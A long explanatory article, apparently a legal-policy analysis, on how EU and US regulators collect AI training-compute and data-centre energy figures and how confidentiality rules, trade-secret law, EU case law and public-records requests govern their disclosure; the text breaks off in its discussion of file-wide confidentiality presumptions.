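# Confidentiality duties and public-records exemptions for AI compute data held by regulators

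## What compute data regulators hold and why developers guard it

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a small town. Governments in Europe and the United States have begun to collect figures on this activity, including how many calculations went into a model, how many chips a company has wired together, and how much power a data centre uses. The industry calls these calculations, and the chips and data centres that perform them, "compute". Compute data are the figures about compute that companies report to public bodies.

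Once a regulator has the figures, separate laws determine who else may see them. Some require officials to keep the figures secret. Others give the public a right to request government documents, with exemptions that usually cover business secrets. The strength of a developer's claim to that protection depends a lot on the figure, because a competitor would learn different things from a count of calculations, a count of chips and an electricity bill.

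### FLOP and the legal thresholds

Computers store most of the numbers inside an AI model in a format called floating point. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations performed during a model's training. This total is easy to confuse with the speed that chip makers advertise, which is measured in operations per second. A chip's share of the total is the speed it actually sustains multiplied by the number of seconds it runs.

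Legislators like total training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research service, treats it as a proxy for a model's capabilities.

European Commission guidelines use 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether something is a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's term for a model that can do a wide range of tasks. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This period can start before training ends, as soon as the provider knows that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. The provider may argue in the same notification that its model poses no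 such risk.

California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same number.

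A threshold of this kind means a developer has to calculate its compute use, but in most places the developer does not have to report the result to anyone.

### Who collects what

The EU comes closest to having a real collection of training-compute figures. *Annex XI* of the EU AI Act requires a provider's technical documentation to include the number of parameters, the number of data points, the computational resources used in training ("e.g. number of floating point operations"), the training time and the energy consumption. But the provider keeps this file and submits it only if asked by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office may therefore have all of these figures for some models but little more than a notice that the model has crossed 10^25 floating point operations for others. The Commission has been able to fine providers since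 2 August 2026, though models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duty unless they carry systemic risk. Article 78 of the Act requires officials who receive the material to keep it confidential.

The United States nearly adopted a similar system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to survey AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government question industry about its capacity to supply national defence. The department sent a mandatory survey to selected developers in January 2024. Covington & Burling's *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024) describes the rule the department proposed that September, which would have required quarterly reports from anyone running or planning a training run above 10^26 operations, and from anyone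 acquiring a very large computing cluster. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. No federal law now requires US developers to report their training compute. The department presumably still holds the answers to the 2024 survey.

California and New York do not require developers to report compute figures either. Under SB 53, developers send California's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents, and the largest ones also send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes much the same filings in New York, plus a statement of who owns the company. The New York law lets a new state office add reporting requirements by regulation, so the office could require compute figures without a new statute.

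Collection of electricity data is growing fastest. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, started voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. It had identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). In April, the agency told senators that it planned a mandatory survey after the pilots. The national survey it proposed in November would cover about 1,400 sites of one megawatt or more, but EIA did not specify in its notice whether companies must answer, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). On 1 December 2026, Congress passed a bill that would have EIA add computing sites to an existing form, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026).

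The governor of Texas ordered an audit of data centres earlier in 2026, and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, now has developers' answers about energy and water use, according to KWBU's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

| Body | What companies report | Legal basis | Compulsory? | Training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Notice of models above 10^25 FLOP; on request, parameters, FLOP, training time and energy | EU AI Act | Yes | Yes |
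| Commerce Department (US) | Answers to a 2024 survey; the quarterly reports remained a proposal | Defense Production Act | The 2024 survey, yes | No duty now |
| EIA (US) | Electricity use, energy sources, site characteristics, server metrics, cooling | 2026 pilots; Form EIA-872 proposed for 2027 | Pilots voluntary; the proposal does not settle it | Not among the listed topics |
| EU data-centre database | Energy, water and related figures for sites of 500 kilowatts or more | Energy Efficiency Directive | Yes | No |
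| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments | SB 53 | Yes | No |
| Department of Financial Services (New York) | Safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments; ownership | RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | No |
| ERCOT (Texas) | Energy and water use | Audit ordered by the governor | State-ordered | Not among the reported topics |

### What a rival can work out from a FLOP total

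A number like 6 × 10^25 looks harmless. It carries more than it seems to because of a simple approximation that people in the field use all the time:

C = 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working backwards through the network to see how the parameter should change takes about four more operations.

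Suppose a developer reports training compute of 6 × 10^25 operations, and a rival has good reason to think that the model has 500 billion parameters. The rival can estimate the number of training tokens by dividing the compute by six times the parameter count: 6 × 10^25 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^11) = 2 × 10^13, or about 20 trillion. That gives the rival some idea of how much data the developer managed to gather or generate.

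A rival could also use the same total to estimate the training budget. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run needs 1.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 42 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $83 million at $2 per chip-hour. A rival who also learns the number of chips can work out how long the run would take. With 20,000 chips, it would take about 87 days. Annex XI puts FLOP and training time in the same item, and dividing FLOP by time gives the cluster's average speed, which a rival could use to estimate its size.

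These estimates depend on their assumptions. If the chips were twice as fast, the hours would halve, and so would the bill at the same hourly price. The $83 million also excludes failed runs, smaller experiments and salaries, which together may well cost more than the final run. A rival who knows C but not N can calculate only the product of N and D. By assuming the commonly used ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the rival would guess about 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, which are both wrong, but not wildly so.

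Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network, so N must be the number of *active* parameters. In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active count, and 18 times too much with the full count. DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours, which works out at a little over 3 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, so the speed assumed in the example above is about right.

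The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* distinguishes this parameter-based method from a hardware-based one, which starts from the chips and how long they ran. It notes that complex architectures make the estimates harder. Having two methods increases a developer's disclosure risk, because either a leaked chip count or a leaked parameter count could be used to estimate the same compute total.

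### Are these figures trade secrets?

Under EU Directive 2016/943, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret (Margoni and King, 2026, *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*). Courts in several member states also expect claims to identify the information precisely, and routinely reject claims over things like "all company information". Compute data should easily meet this requirement because it consists of specific numbers.

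A FLOP total that the developer has never published is probably still secret even if outsiders have estimated it. Margoni and King argue that guesswork about how a developer selected its training data would probably not make that method "readily accessible" in the legal sense, and the same reasoning seems to apply to FLOP estimates. The developer controls whether it meets the third condition, since it can limit which staff see the figure and bind its contractors to confidentiality. Commercial value is harder to establish. The worked example gives a rival a budget and a rough idea of the data, but not the choice of data, the architecture and the many training decisions that make one model better than another at the same cost. Any value the total has also fades as newer models replace the old one. The trade-secret claim seems sound for a current frontier model but much weaker for one that is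 three years old.

A chip count probably has more commercial value, at least for a cluster still under construction. Rivals could use it to estimate roughly how large the next model could be and when to expect it, and suppliers could use it to judge how badly the buyer needs them. Builders, chip vendors and cloud providers all know something about the count, so the developer depends on its contracts to satisfy the third condition. The developer's own publicity is a bigger threat, because a company that has told investors how large a cluster is can hardly claim to a regulator later that the size is secret.

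A site's power use is the hardest of these figures to defend as confidential. The local utility reads the meter, grid planners have the peak demand that the operator requested, and neighbours can see the substation. The claim could still succeed, because none of this makes the exact figure generally known, particularly if the utility owes its customer confidentiality. Much depends on how detailed the data are. An annual total reveals little about what happened inside the site, but a rival with a detailed load curve might be able to tell when a training run began and ended. *Information Is Power*, a paper by Maksimov for the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that training makes demand jump or drop in under a second, while serving users draws steadier power.

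Margoni and King read the AI Act's confidentiality rules as restricting what authorities may pass on, so a developer must still report information to them even if it passes the test. The Act protects "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets, and they want regulators to read that phrase narrowly, applying the same three conditions, so that companies cannot label whatever they like confidential. US freedom-of-information law defines trade secrets more narrowly but has a separate, much wider category for confidential commercial information.

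### What developers publish

None of the laws in the table requires developers to publish their training compute. The transparency report under SB 53 includes the release date, languages and intended uses, and the largest developers also include summaries of their risk assessments. Under the AI Act, developers publish a summary of training content but report the FLOP figure to the AI Office.

That leaves disclosure to each company, and companies took different approaches early on. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's training compute, size and hardware, citing competition and safety. In 2024, Meta reported that it used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, well above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and DeepSeek published the details used above. Meta and DeepSeek had less to lose by disclosing because both released their models for download, and anyone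 who downloads a model can count its parameters.

The evidence about disclosure is better for electricity use, and it shows that companies disclose very little. Most of the big operators publish one total for the whole company, so Amazon's figure, as Maksimov points out, could combine data centres with grocery stores and warehouses. A 2024 analysis of thirteen major AI data centre operators, cited by Maksimov, found that only Google revealed the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, found that few companies report comprehensive figures, because they regard the details as proprietary.

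Without developers' data, outsiders have to rely on assumptions. One researcher estimated in 2023 that a ChatGPT query used about 3 watt-hours. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query to a newer model. Better chips and a different model explain some of the tenfold gap, but much of it comes from different assumptions about query length, model design and how heavily the chips were used, most of which the developers know.

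### Who wants the figures public

Energy researchers have the clearest need for this data. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres could take 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with scenarios from 9.5% to 15.3%. The estimate is based on expected equipment shipments and models of each device's power draw, a sensible method when meter readings from the sites are not available. Better data would not remove all the uncertainty in that range, since part of it is about how much companies will build, but it would at least establish how much electricity data centres use now.

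Grid operators face the same problem more urgently. In Virginia, a voltage fluctuation once caused 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid and switch to their own generators, and operators had to cut power-plant output quickly to prevent wider outages. Planners want load data so that they can simulate such events in advance, which does not strictly require making the data public.

Residents and their representatives want at least some of this data made public, because data centres can affect what everyone else pays for power. *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, presents the data as a way to hold companies to their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs. A national total would not help much with that. People who live near a site want figures for that site, and those are the figures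 operators most want to withhold.

Rival firms want the figures for the reasons already given, and developers guard them for the same reasons. Rivals also have a more respectable interest in the figures. Crossing the 10^25 line brings costs, so a company that honestly declares its training run has a stake in someone being able to check a competitor that says it stayed below. The California Legislature listed competition among its reasons for SB 53, finding that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust".

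Maksimov wants Congress to make reporting compulsory but accepts that data protection is a key barrier to detailed disclosure, and suggests that EIA anonymise and aggregate the answers before releasing them. That would serve the researchers well but would hardly help the neighbours. In Texas, ERCOT instead began asking developers in December 2026 for permission to disclose their audit responses.

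## Professional secrecy under the EU AI Act

If the developer in the worked example above, whose model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, wants to sell the model in the EU, the AI Act requires it to record that total in its technical documentation. At first, the developer keeps the number in its own files. Later, the number can reach the AI Office, outside experts who work for the office, national authorities, regulators in other countries and, if the Commission moves to fine someone, a rival's lawyers. Most of these people owe a duty of professional secrecy, which forbids EU officials and those working for them from disclosing protected information they learn in their work.

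### How the figure reaches the AI Office

The AI Office is notified that a model has crossed the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations before it receives the model's technical documentation. The notice must include enough information to show that the model crossed the threshold, and an approximate compute figure would probably suffice.

The office receives the exact total when it requests the documentation, and it has begun sending requests. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI") models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, found them less simple than the title suggested. Providers of models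 with systemic risk got extra questions about the duties that apply only to them.

The same documentation must state the model's energy consumption. A developer that does not know this figure may estimate it from the computational resources used, according to the Annex XI text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, the example run needs 1.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run uses about 58 gigawatt-hours. Anyone who sees the energy figure and can guess the speed and power draw of each chip can reverse the calculation to recover the FLOP total, so an official who redacts one figure has to redact the other as well.

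Articles 53(7) and 55(3) of the AI Act apply the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to information that authorities obtain from providers of general-purpose models, expressly including trade secrets. Article 53(7) covers information obtained under the duties of all such providers, including the Annex XI documentation. Article 55(3) covers information obtained under the extra duties for models with systemic risk, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Neither covers the Article 52 notice that a model's training compute has crossed 10^25 floating-point operations, but this makes no practical difference because Article 78 applies to anything officials obtain in carrying out their tasks.

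The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Despite professional secrecy, a rival can usually infer from the list that a model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, although the Commission can also list models trained with less compute for other reasons.

### When Article 78 began to apply

Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. Article 113 sets the Act's application dates, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* lists Article 78 among the parts that apply from that date. A banner above the same site's *Article 78* instead gives 2 August 2026, which is when most of the Act started to apply.

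The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that providers of the most advanced models had to comply from August 2025, including by notifying the Commission, even though it could not enforce those duties until August 2026. If the banner were right, only the general duty of professional secrecy in the EU treaties would have protected the notices sent during that year.

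The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, simplified parts of the Act and delayed others, but did not change Article 78 or its start date. It did create new ways for compute data to reach officials. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which would include a developer's own chatbot. In supervising them, it can demand information, enter business premises and copy records. The office could therefore obtain a FLOP total it had not requested among files copied during an inspection of the chatbot business. It may use information collected under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act, but it must share the findings of its outside monitoring with the relevant national authorities.

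### What Article 78 requires

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* sets out all five paragraphs of the article. Paragraph 1 binds the Commission, the national authorities that police the market, the private bodies that certify products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation". The last group is broad enough to include a contractor who maintains the AI Office's servers.

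These people must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain in order to protect several interests. The first is confidential business information and trade secrets, which includes a FLOP total. The duty also protects inspections and investigations, public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and classified information. A FLOP total that no longer has commercial value could therefore still be confidential because releasing it would undermine an investigation.

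Officials have to do all this "in accordance with Union or national law", so what they may disclose under Article 78 depends on other laws. The article also makes an exception for the cases listed in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive. These are exercising free expression, exposing wrongdoing in the public interest, disclosures by workers to their representatives, and protecting a legitimate interest recognised by law. An engineer who uses the AI Office's whistleblower tool to report that an employer understated its training compute has a good claim to the exception for wrongdoing. The "legitimate interest" case is harder to apply to compute data. Copyright holders have an obvious interest in knowing what data a developer used, but it is difficult to name anyone with a comparable legal right that depends on the number of operations.

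Paragraph 2 first limits authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" to assess the risk posed by AI systems and to exercise their powers. A developer would struggle to use this limit against a request for its FLOP total, since Annex XI names floating-point operations as an example of what the documentation should contain. It would have a better argument against handing over an hourly power log or the plans for its next cluster, because Annex XI lists neither and the office would have to explain which of its powers required them.

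The same paragraph requires authorities to put effective cybersecurity measures in place and to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. The deletion duty will probably be less strict in practice than it sounds, because the Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, which pauses while a court case is pending. An official could therefore justify keeping a FLOP total for a decade. The Act also provides for the number to be kept for a long time elsewhere, since a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative who keeps the documentation available for ten years after the model goes on the market.

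Most of paragraph 3 concerns AI systems used by police, border and asylum authorities. Where disclosure would jeopardise security, nobody may release information that authorities have exchanged in confidence without first consulting the national authority that supplied it and the body using the system. If a police force builds such a system itself, the technical documentation stays on its premises and only inspectors with security clearance may see it. Private developers get weaker protection, since their documentation leaves their premises.

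Under Article 78(4), confidentiality does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, and it does not override duties to give evidence under criminal law. National authorities can ask a developer for the Annex XI file directly. A national inspector investigating a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool built on someone else's model, can also obtain information about the model through the AI Office, and Article 78 then binds the inspector. Since the omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also get information from the market authority when they need it for their work. Training compute would seldom matter in a recruitment-discrimination case, so these bodies should rarely receive a FLOP total, but each additional holder is another that could leak it.

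Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary, if an arrangement between them guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". It does not define "adequate" or require anyone to notify the developer or ask its permission. Whether the information stays confidential would depend heavily on the receiving country's public-records law. A US agency that received the compute figure would need an exemption under the Freedom of Information Act to withhold it, even if the arrangement guaranteed confidentiality.

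### The treaty duty and the courts' test

EU officials who apply the AI Act are also bound by Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which long predates AI regulation. It forbids members of the EU institutions, officials and other staff from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. It mentions in particular "information about undertakings, their business relations or their cost components". A training compute total is close to a cost component, since a rival can convert 6 × 10^25 FLOP into a cost of roughly $83 million.

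Neither Article 339 nor Article 78 defines which business information professional secrecy covers. The EU courts developed a test in cases about cartels and financial supervision. In *Bank Austria* (2006), a bank that the Commission had fined for its part in a cartel objected to the published version of the decision. The court held that professional secrecy covers information if only a limited number of people know it, if disclosure could seriously harm the person who supplied it or someone else, and if the interests at risk objectively deserve protection. The bank lost because a company's interest in hiding the details of its own offence does not deserve protection.

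In *Baumeister* (2018), an investor who had lost money to a fraudulent firm asked the German financial regulator for its documents on the firm. The Court of Justice held that not everything in a supervisor's file is automatically secret. Information is confidential if it is not public and its release would probably harm the interests of whoever supplied it, the interests of a third party, or the proper functioning of the supervisory system. Under this test, the harm does not have to be "serious", and harm to supervision alone is enough. This could help the AI Office, which might argue that developers would report less openly if their figures were made public.

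Under *Baumeister* and *Evonik Degussa* (2017), another cartel case, courts presume that business information at least five years old is historical and no longer secret. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the information is still an essential element of its own commercial position or someone else's. The presumption applies only to commercial secrecy, so information that is confidential for another reason, such as a supervisor's methods, does not lose protection merely because it is five years old.

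These rules come from cartel and banking cases, but it is a fairly safe inference that they also apply to the AI Act, because Article 339 binds the AI Office's staff as it binds the officials who handle cartels, and Article 78 requires them to respect confidentiality in accordance with EU law.

### A FLOP total after one year and after six

One year after training, the example total of 6 × 10^25 would probably qualify for protection. Only some of the developer's staff, the AI Office, and perhaps the developer's cloud provider know it, and the developer's ordinary competitive interest deserves protection.

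Serious harm is harder to prove and depends on what rivals already know. The compute total is worth little to a rival if the developer has kept both the parameter count and the token count secret, and more if one of them is public. If both are public, a rival can calculate the total, so there is hardly a secret left to protect. A developer claiming serious harm should therefore explain what a competitor could work out by combining the total with information already available. A general statement that competitors would find the total useful ought not to be enough.

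If the developer told the Commission that its model stayed below 10^25 FLOP when the true total was higher, that total would be evidence of a breach. *Bank Austria* suggests that the developer could not keep the breach confidential by calling the total a business secret. The developer might still keep the exact figure from being published, since the Commission can show the breach by stating only that training compute was above the threshold.

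After six years, the figure is presumed to have lost its protection. The courts count the age of the information, so the period should start when training ends, not when the file reaches Brussels. To keep the figure protected, the developer would have to show that it remains essential to its market position, which is hard in an industry that keeps scaling up. If the largest training runs grew only threefold each year, a six-year-old total would be about one seven-hundredth of the current level (3^6 = 729). The developer's best argument would be that the old figure would reveal a method it still uses to choose datasets.

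Five years also looks long for AI, because a frontier model can be out of date within a year or two, while a hydrogen peroxide plant, the sort of asset at issue in *Evonik Degussa*, earns money for decades. An authority does not have to wait five years, however. A three-year-old FLOP total is not presumed to be out of date, but it must still meet the harm test, which may be difficult by then. Data about buildings age more slowly. A company that still trains models at a six-year-old site could plausibly argue that the site's power capacity or layout remains essential.

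When a figure loses its commercial protection, the AI Office has one fewer ground for refusing a request for it from a member of the public. The office still does not have to publish the figure.

### Outside experts

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) took effect on 10 August 2026 and governs two situations in which compute data are shared beyond the AI Office's staff. One is the evaluation of a model by outside experts. The Commission can require the provider to give these experts access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. An expert with that access may learn a good deal about the provider's hardware, in addition to anything in the Annex XI file.

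Under Article 3, the Commission must assess an expert's security protocols before appointing them. It must also consider the expert's ties to the industry, including contracts with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests, commit to keeping sensitive information confidential under Article 78, and comply with Article 339. They must also secure data and delete it when it is no longer needed. The provider may raise concerns about an expert's independence or competence, and the Commission may end the appointment if the expert's security measures fail.

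Experts must stay independent during their appointment, but Article 3 sets no waiting period before they can work for another AI company. The treaty duty of secrecy continues after the appointment ends, which helps against deliberate disclosure. It helps less against an expert who remembers that a successful training run took 6 × 10^25 FLOP and lets that figure guide plans for a run at another company.

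The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. This makes sense because a provider that could watch the tests might learn to pass them. But turning off logging also deprives the provider of records that could help trace a leak.

### Access to the Commission's file

The other situation arises when the Commission accuses a provider of breaking the Act. The accused company has a right to see the evidence, and some of it may belong to other companies. Suppose the Commission believes that developer A should have notified it about a model. The Commission's file might contain a cloud company's records of the chip-hours it sold to A, and a FLOP total from developer B for comparison. A already knows its own figures, so Article 8 matters mainly to B and the cloud company.

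A sees nothing until the Commission sends its preliminary findings. A can then request the documents that those findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. The full, unredacted file goes only to a limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts whom A has engaged but does not employ, and whose names the Commission knows in advance. They may not show or describe the documents to anyone who has not signed the terms, and they may use them only in these or related proceedings. The Commission can make them read some or all of the documents at its premises.

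If A's advisers decide that A itself has to see something, they have one week to ask for a non-confidential version or for more people to join the group. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, where A could not otherwise defend itself properly. It then asks B for consent and, if B refuses, decides the terms itself. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can also redact a document or withhold it from the advisers if the probable harm to B outweighs the document's importance for A's defence.

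An adviser who takes a job with A, or with another company in the same market, during the investigation or within three years of its end must inform the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. This reporting duty does not prevent the move, but it is more than Article 3 requires of the Commission's own experts.

This arrangement is familiar to competition lawyers. It suits a ten-thousand-page file, which nobody could memorise, better than a FLOP total, which an adviser can easily remember and repeat. No technical control can prevent that, so the protection depends on the advisers' professional standing and what they would lose by breaking the terms. B should therefore ask the Commission to put a range in the file, rather than the exact figure, wherever a range would be enough.

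### How a company claims confidentiality, and how it can lose it

Article 9 prohibits the Commission from disclosing business secrets in documents it obtained for proceedings of this kind, apart from the access just described. The Commission can make companies identify their own secrets. It may ask a company to mark each confidential passage and say who should not see it. It may also set a deadline for the company to justify every claim, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what each redaction removes.

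The redacted version could replace the example total, "6 × 10^25", with "between 10^25 and 10^26" and describe the deletion as "total training compute in FLOP". A rival who believes the model has 500 billion parameters could then calculate only that it was trained on between 3 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, which is close to useless. A reader could still see that the model had crossed the EU threshold.

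If a company ignores these requests, the Commission "may consider" that the information contains no secrets. Because this wording gives the Commission a choice, a missed deadline does not by itself make a figure public, but the company risks losing its protection.

The Commission can also reject a company's properly made confidentiality claim, either because the information is not confidential or because there is an overriding interest in disclosure. It must then tell the company what it intends to disclose and give it one week to object. If the company does not object, disclosure can go ahead. If it does, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least one week after the company is notified. The company can use that time to ask the EU's General Court to suspend the decision. A large developer with lawyers in Brussels can meet these deadlines, but a small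 cloud company whose customer records appear in someone else's case may not realise that it has a deadline.

Companies that volunteer information take a further risk, because they agree that the accused company may get access to it under Article 8. For example, a developer that reports a rival and attaches its own compute figures for comparison agrees that the rival's advisers may see them.

These procedures apply only in proceedings that could end in a fine. If a developer answered an AI Office request in August 2026, Article 78 protects the answer, but it sets no procedure for marking secrets, no deadline for defending them and no penalty for claiming too much. If the Commission later opens a case and puts the answer in its file, it can then ask the developer to mark the secrets. Until that happens, none of these rules requires the developer to separate its real secrets from the rest of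 its answer.

### Who should decide what is secret

Margoni and King argue that a public authority should make this decision. Under what they call authority-mediated trade secrecy, the company must show why a particular piece of information is secret. The authority then decides and records its reasons, and a court can review the result. Even if the claim succeeds, the company must provide an intelligible general description. They also want a public register of past decisions, with the companies' names removed, so that everyone can see which claims succeed. An entry might read "total training compute, frontier model, 14 months old, claim upheld".

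Much of the argument relies on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, which the Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A credit-scoring company had refused to explain fully how it used someone's personal data, citing trade secrets. The Court held that the company had to give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which would weigh the interests in that particular case, and that national law could not automatically give trade secrecy priority. *Antea Polska* (2022) applied a similar approach to public contracts. An authority may not simply accept a bidder's claim that part of its bid is secret. It has to ask for reasons, check them, and release the essential content in neutral form where it can.

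Margoni and King write about the public summary of training data, and only part of their argument applies to compute. They want a presumption in favour of transparency because people need the summary to exercise other rights, especially copyright. No one needs a FLOP total for that purpose. *CK* is also a weak precedent here because it concerned a person's right to information about their own data. *Antea Polska* is closer, since a public body there held one company's commercial information and a competitor wanted to see it. It supports the part of the argument that does apply to compute, that the holder of a secret should not decide whether it is one.

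In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues that Article 78 favours secrecy so heavily that a company can hold off the regulator merely by claiming confidentiality. He proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure setting. His fear seems exaggerated for FLOP totals, because Annex XI requires the figure, Article 78 governs what officials do with it afterwards, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses to hand it over. His concern is more justified for data that Annex XI does not list, because a provider can spend months disputing whether the request is strictly necessary.

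There is also a reasonable case for deferring to the company. It knows its market and which harmless-looking numbers a rival could combine. An official might release a cluster's average power draw without realising that a published chip specification turns it into a chip count. The office can't take back a figure it wrongly released, whereas it can release a wrongly withheld one the following year. Expertise also costs money, and Margoni and King themselves worry that a shortage of administrative capacity could become the bottleneck. Deference might also keep relations friendly, and the European Commission's *Recital 167* gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities as the purpose of the confidentiality rules.

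The weakness of deference is that the company risks nothing by claiming secrecy. A lawyer will never get into trouble for stamping "confidential" on every page, so the office soon can't use the stamp to identify what is sensitive. The office should hear the company first because of what it knows, and should give weight to its reasons, but the company should not make the final decision. Article 9 strikes roughly this balance, with the company explaining its claim and the Commission deciding after a pause. The office can check the explanation for a FLOP total without much help, because the formula that makes the number sensitive is public. It will depend more on the company's account when the data concern cluster design.

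The AI Office could include most of this in its routine requests without a new law. It could ask every provider for the exact total for the office's own use, a range that the office may share with others, and a sentence or two on what a rival could learn from the exact total but not from the range.

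## Public requests for documents held by EU institutions

Professional secrecy stops AI Office officials from volunteering a developer's FLOP total, but members of the public can also ask for it. Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's main public-records law, gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right to see documents held by the Parliament, the Council and the Commission, including the Commission's AI Office. Requesters do not have to explain why they want a document. A rival developer with a subsidiary in Dublin therefore has the same right as a journalist, and the Commission can hardly release a figure to the journalist and then withhold it from the rival.

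The public has a stronger right to environmental information, which includes figures on energy. In 2024 the Commission adopted a data-centre regulation with a secrecy clause that conflicts with this right, and legal scholars, journalists and members of the European Parliament have since criticised the clause.

### How the Commission handles a request

A request can be an ordinary email, as long as it describes the documents precisely enough for staff to find them. The Commission has 15 working days from registration to answer, and can take 15 more in exceptional cases. If it refuses all or part of the request, the requester has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider, through a "confirmatory application". The same time limits then apply to the Commission. If it misses them, the requester can treat its silence as a refusal.

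After a second refusal, the requester can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. The court can annul the refusal, but the Commission then decides again and may refuse on better grounds. A court case often takes more than a year, and the loser usually pays the other side's costs. Complaining to the Ombudsman is free, and the Ombudsman can inspect the disputed documents but can only recommend that the Commission release them.

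Article 4(2) of the regulation contains the exceptions that matter most for compute data. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, or the purpose of an inspection, investigation or audit. Neither exception applies if there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The courts require the Commission to show that harm is reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical. They have also held that requesters can't establish an overriding public interest just by appealing to the general value of transparency.

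If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. It must consult the company that supplied the document, unless it is clear whether the document should be released. The company cannot veto a release, but it can go to court to try to stop it.

### When the Commission can presume a whole file is confidential

Normally the Commission has to examine each document and explain why disclosure would do harm before refusing to release it. In *Technische Glaswerke Ilmenau* (2010), a German glassmaker had asked for documents from state-aid cases, in which the Commission checks whether a government's subsidy is legal. The state-aid rules let only the government concerned consult the file. The Court of Justice held that the Commission could presume the whole file confidential without examining each document, because companies could otherwise use a public-records request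 to get round those rules.

The EU courts later accepted similar presumptions for merger files (*Odile Jacob*, 2012), infringement proceedings against member states (*LPN*, 2013) and cartel files (*EnBW*, 2014). Where a presumption applies, the Commission can refuse access to the entire file without examining each document, and it does not have to offer partial access. Requesters can still argue that a particular document falls outside the presumption or that an overriding public interest requires its release, but both are hard to show without having seen the document.

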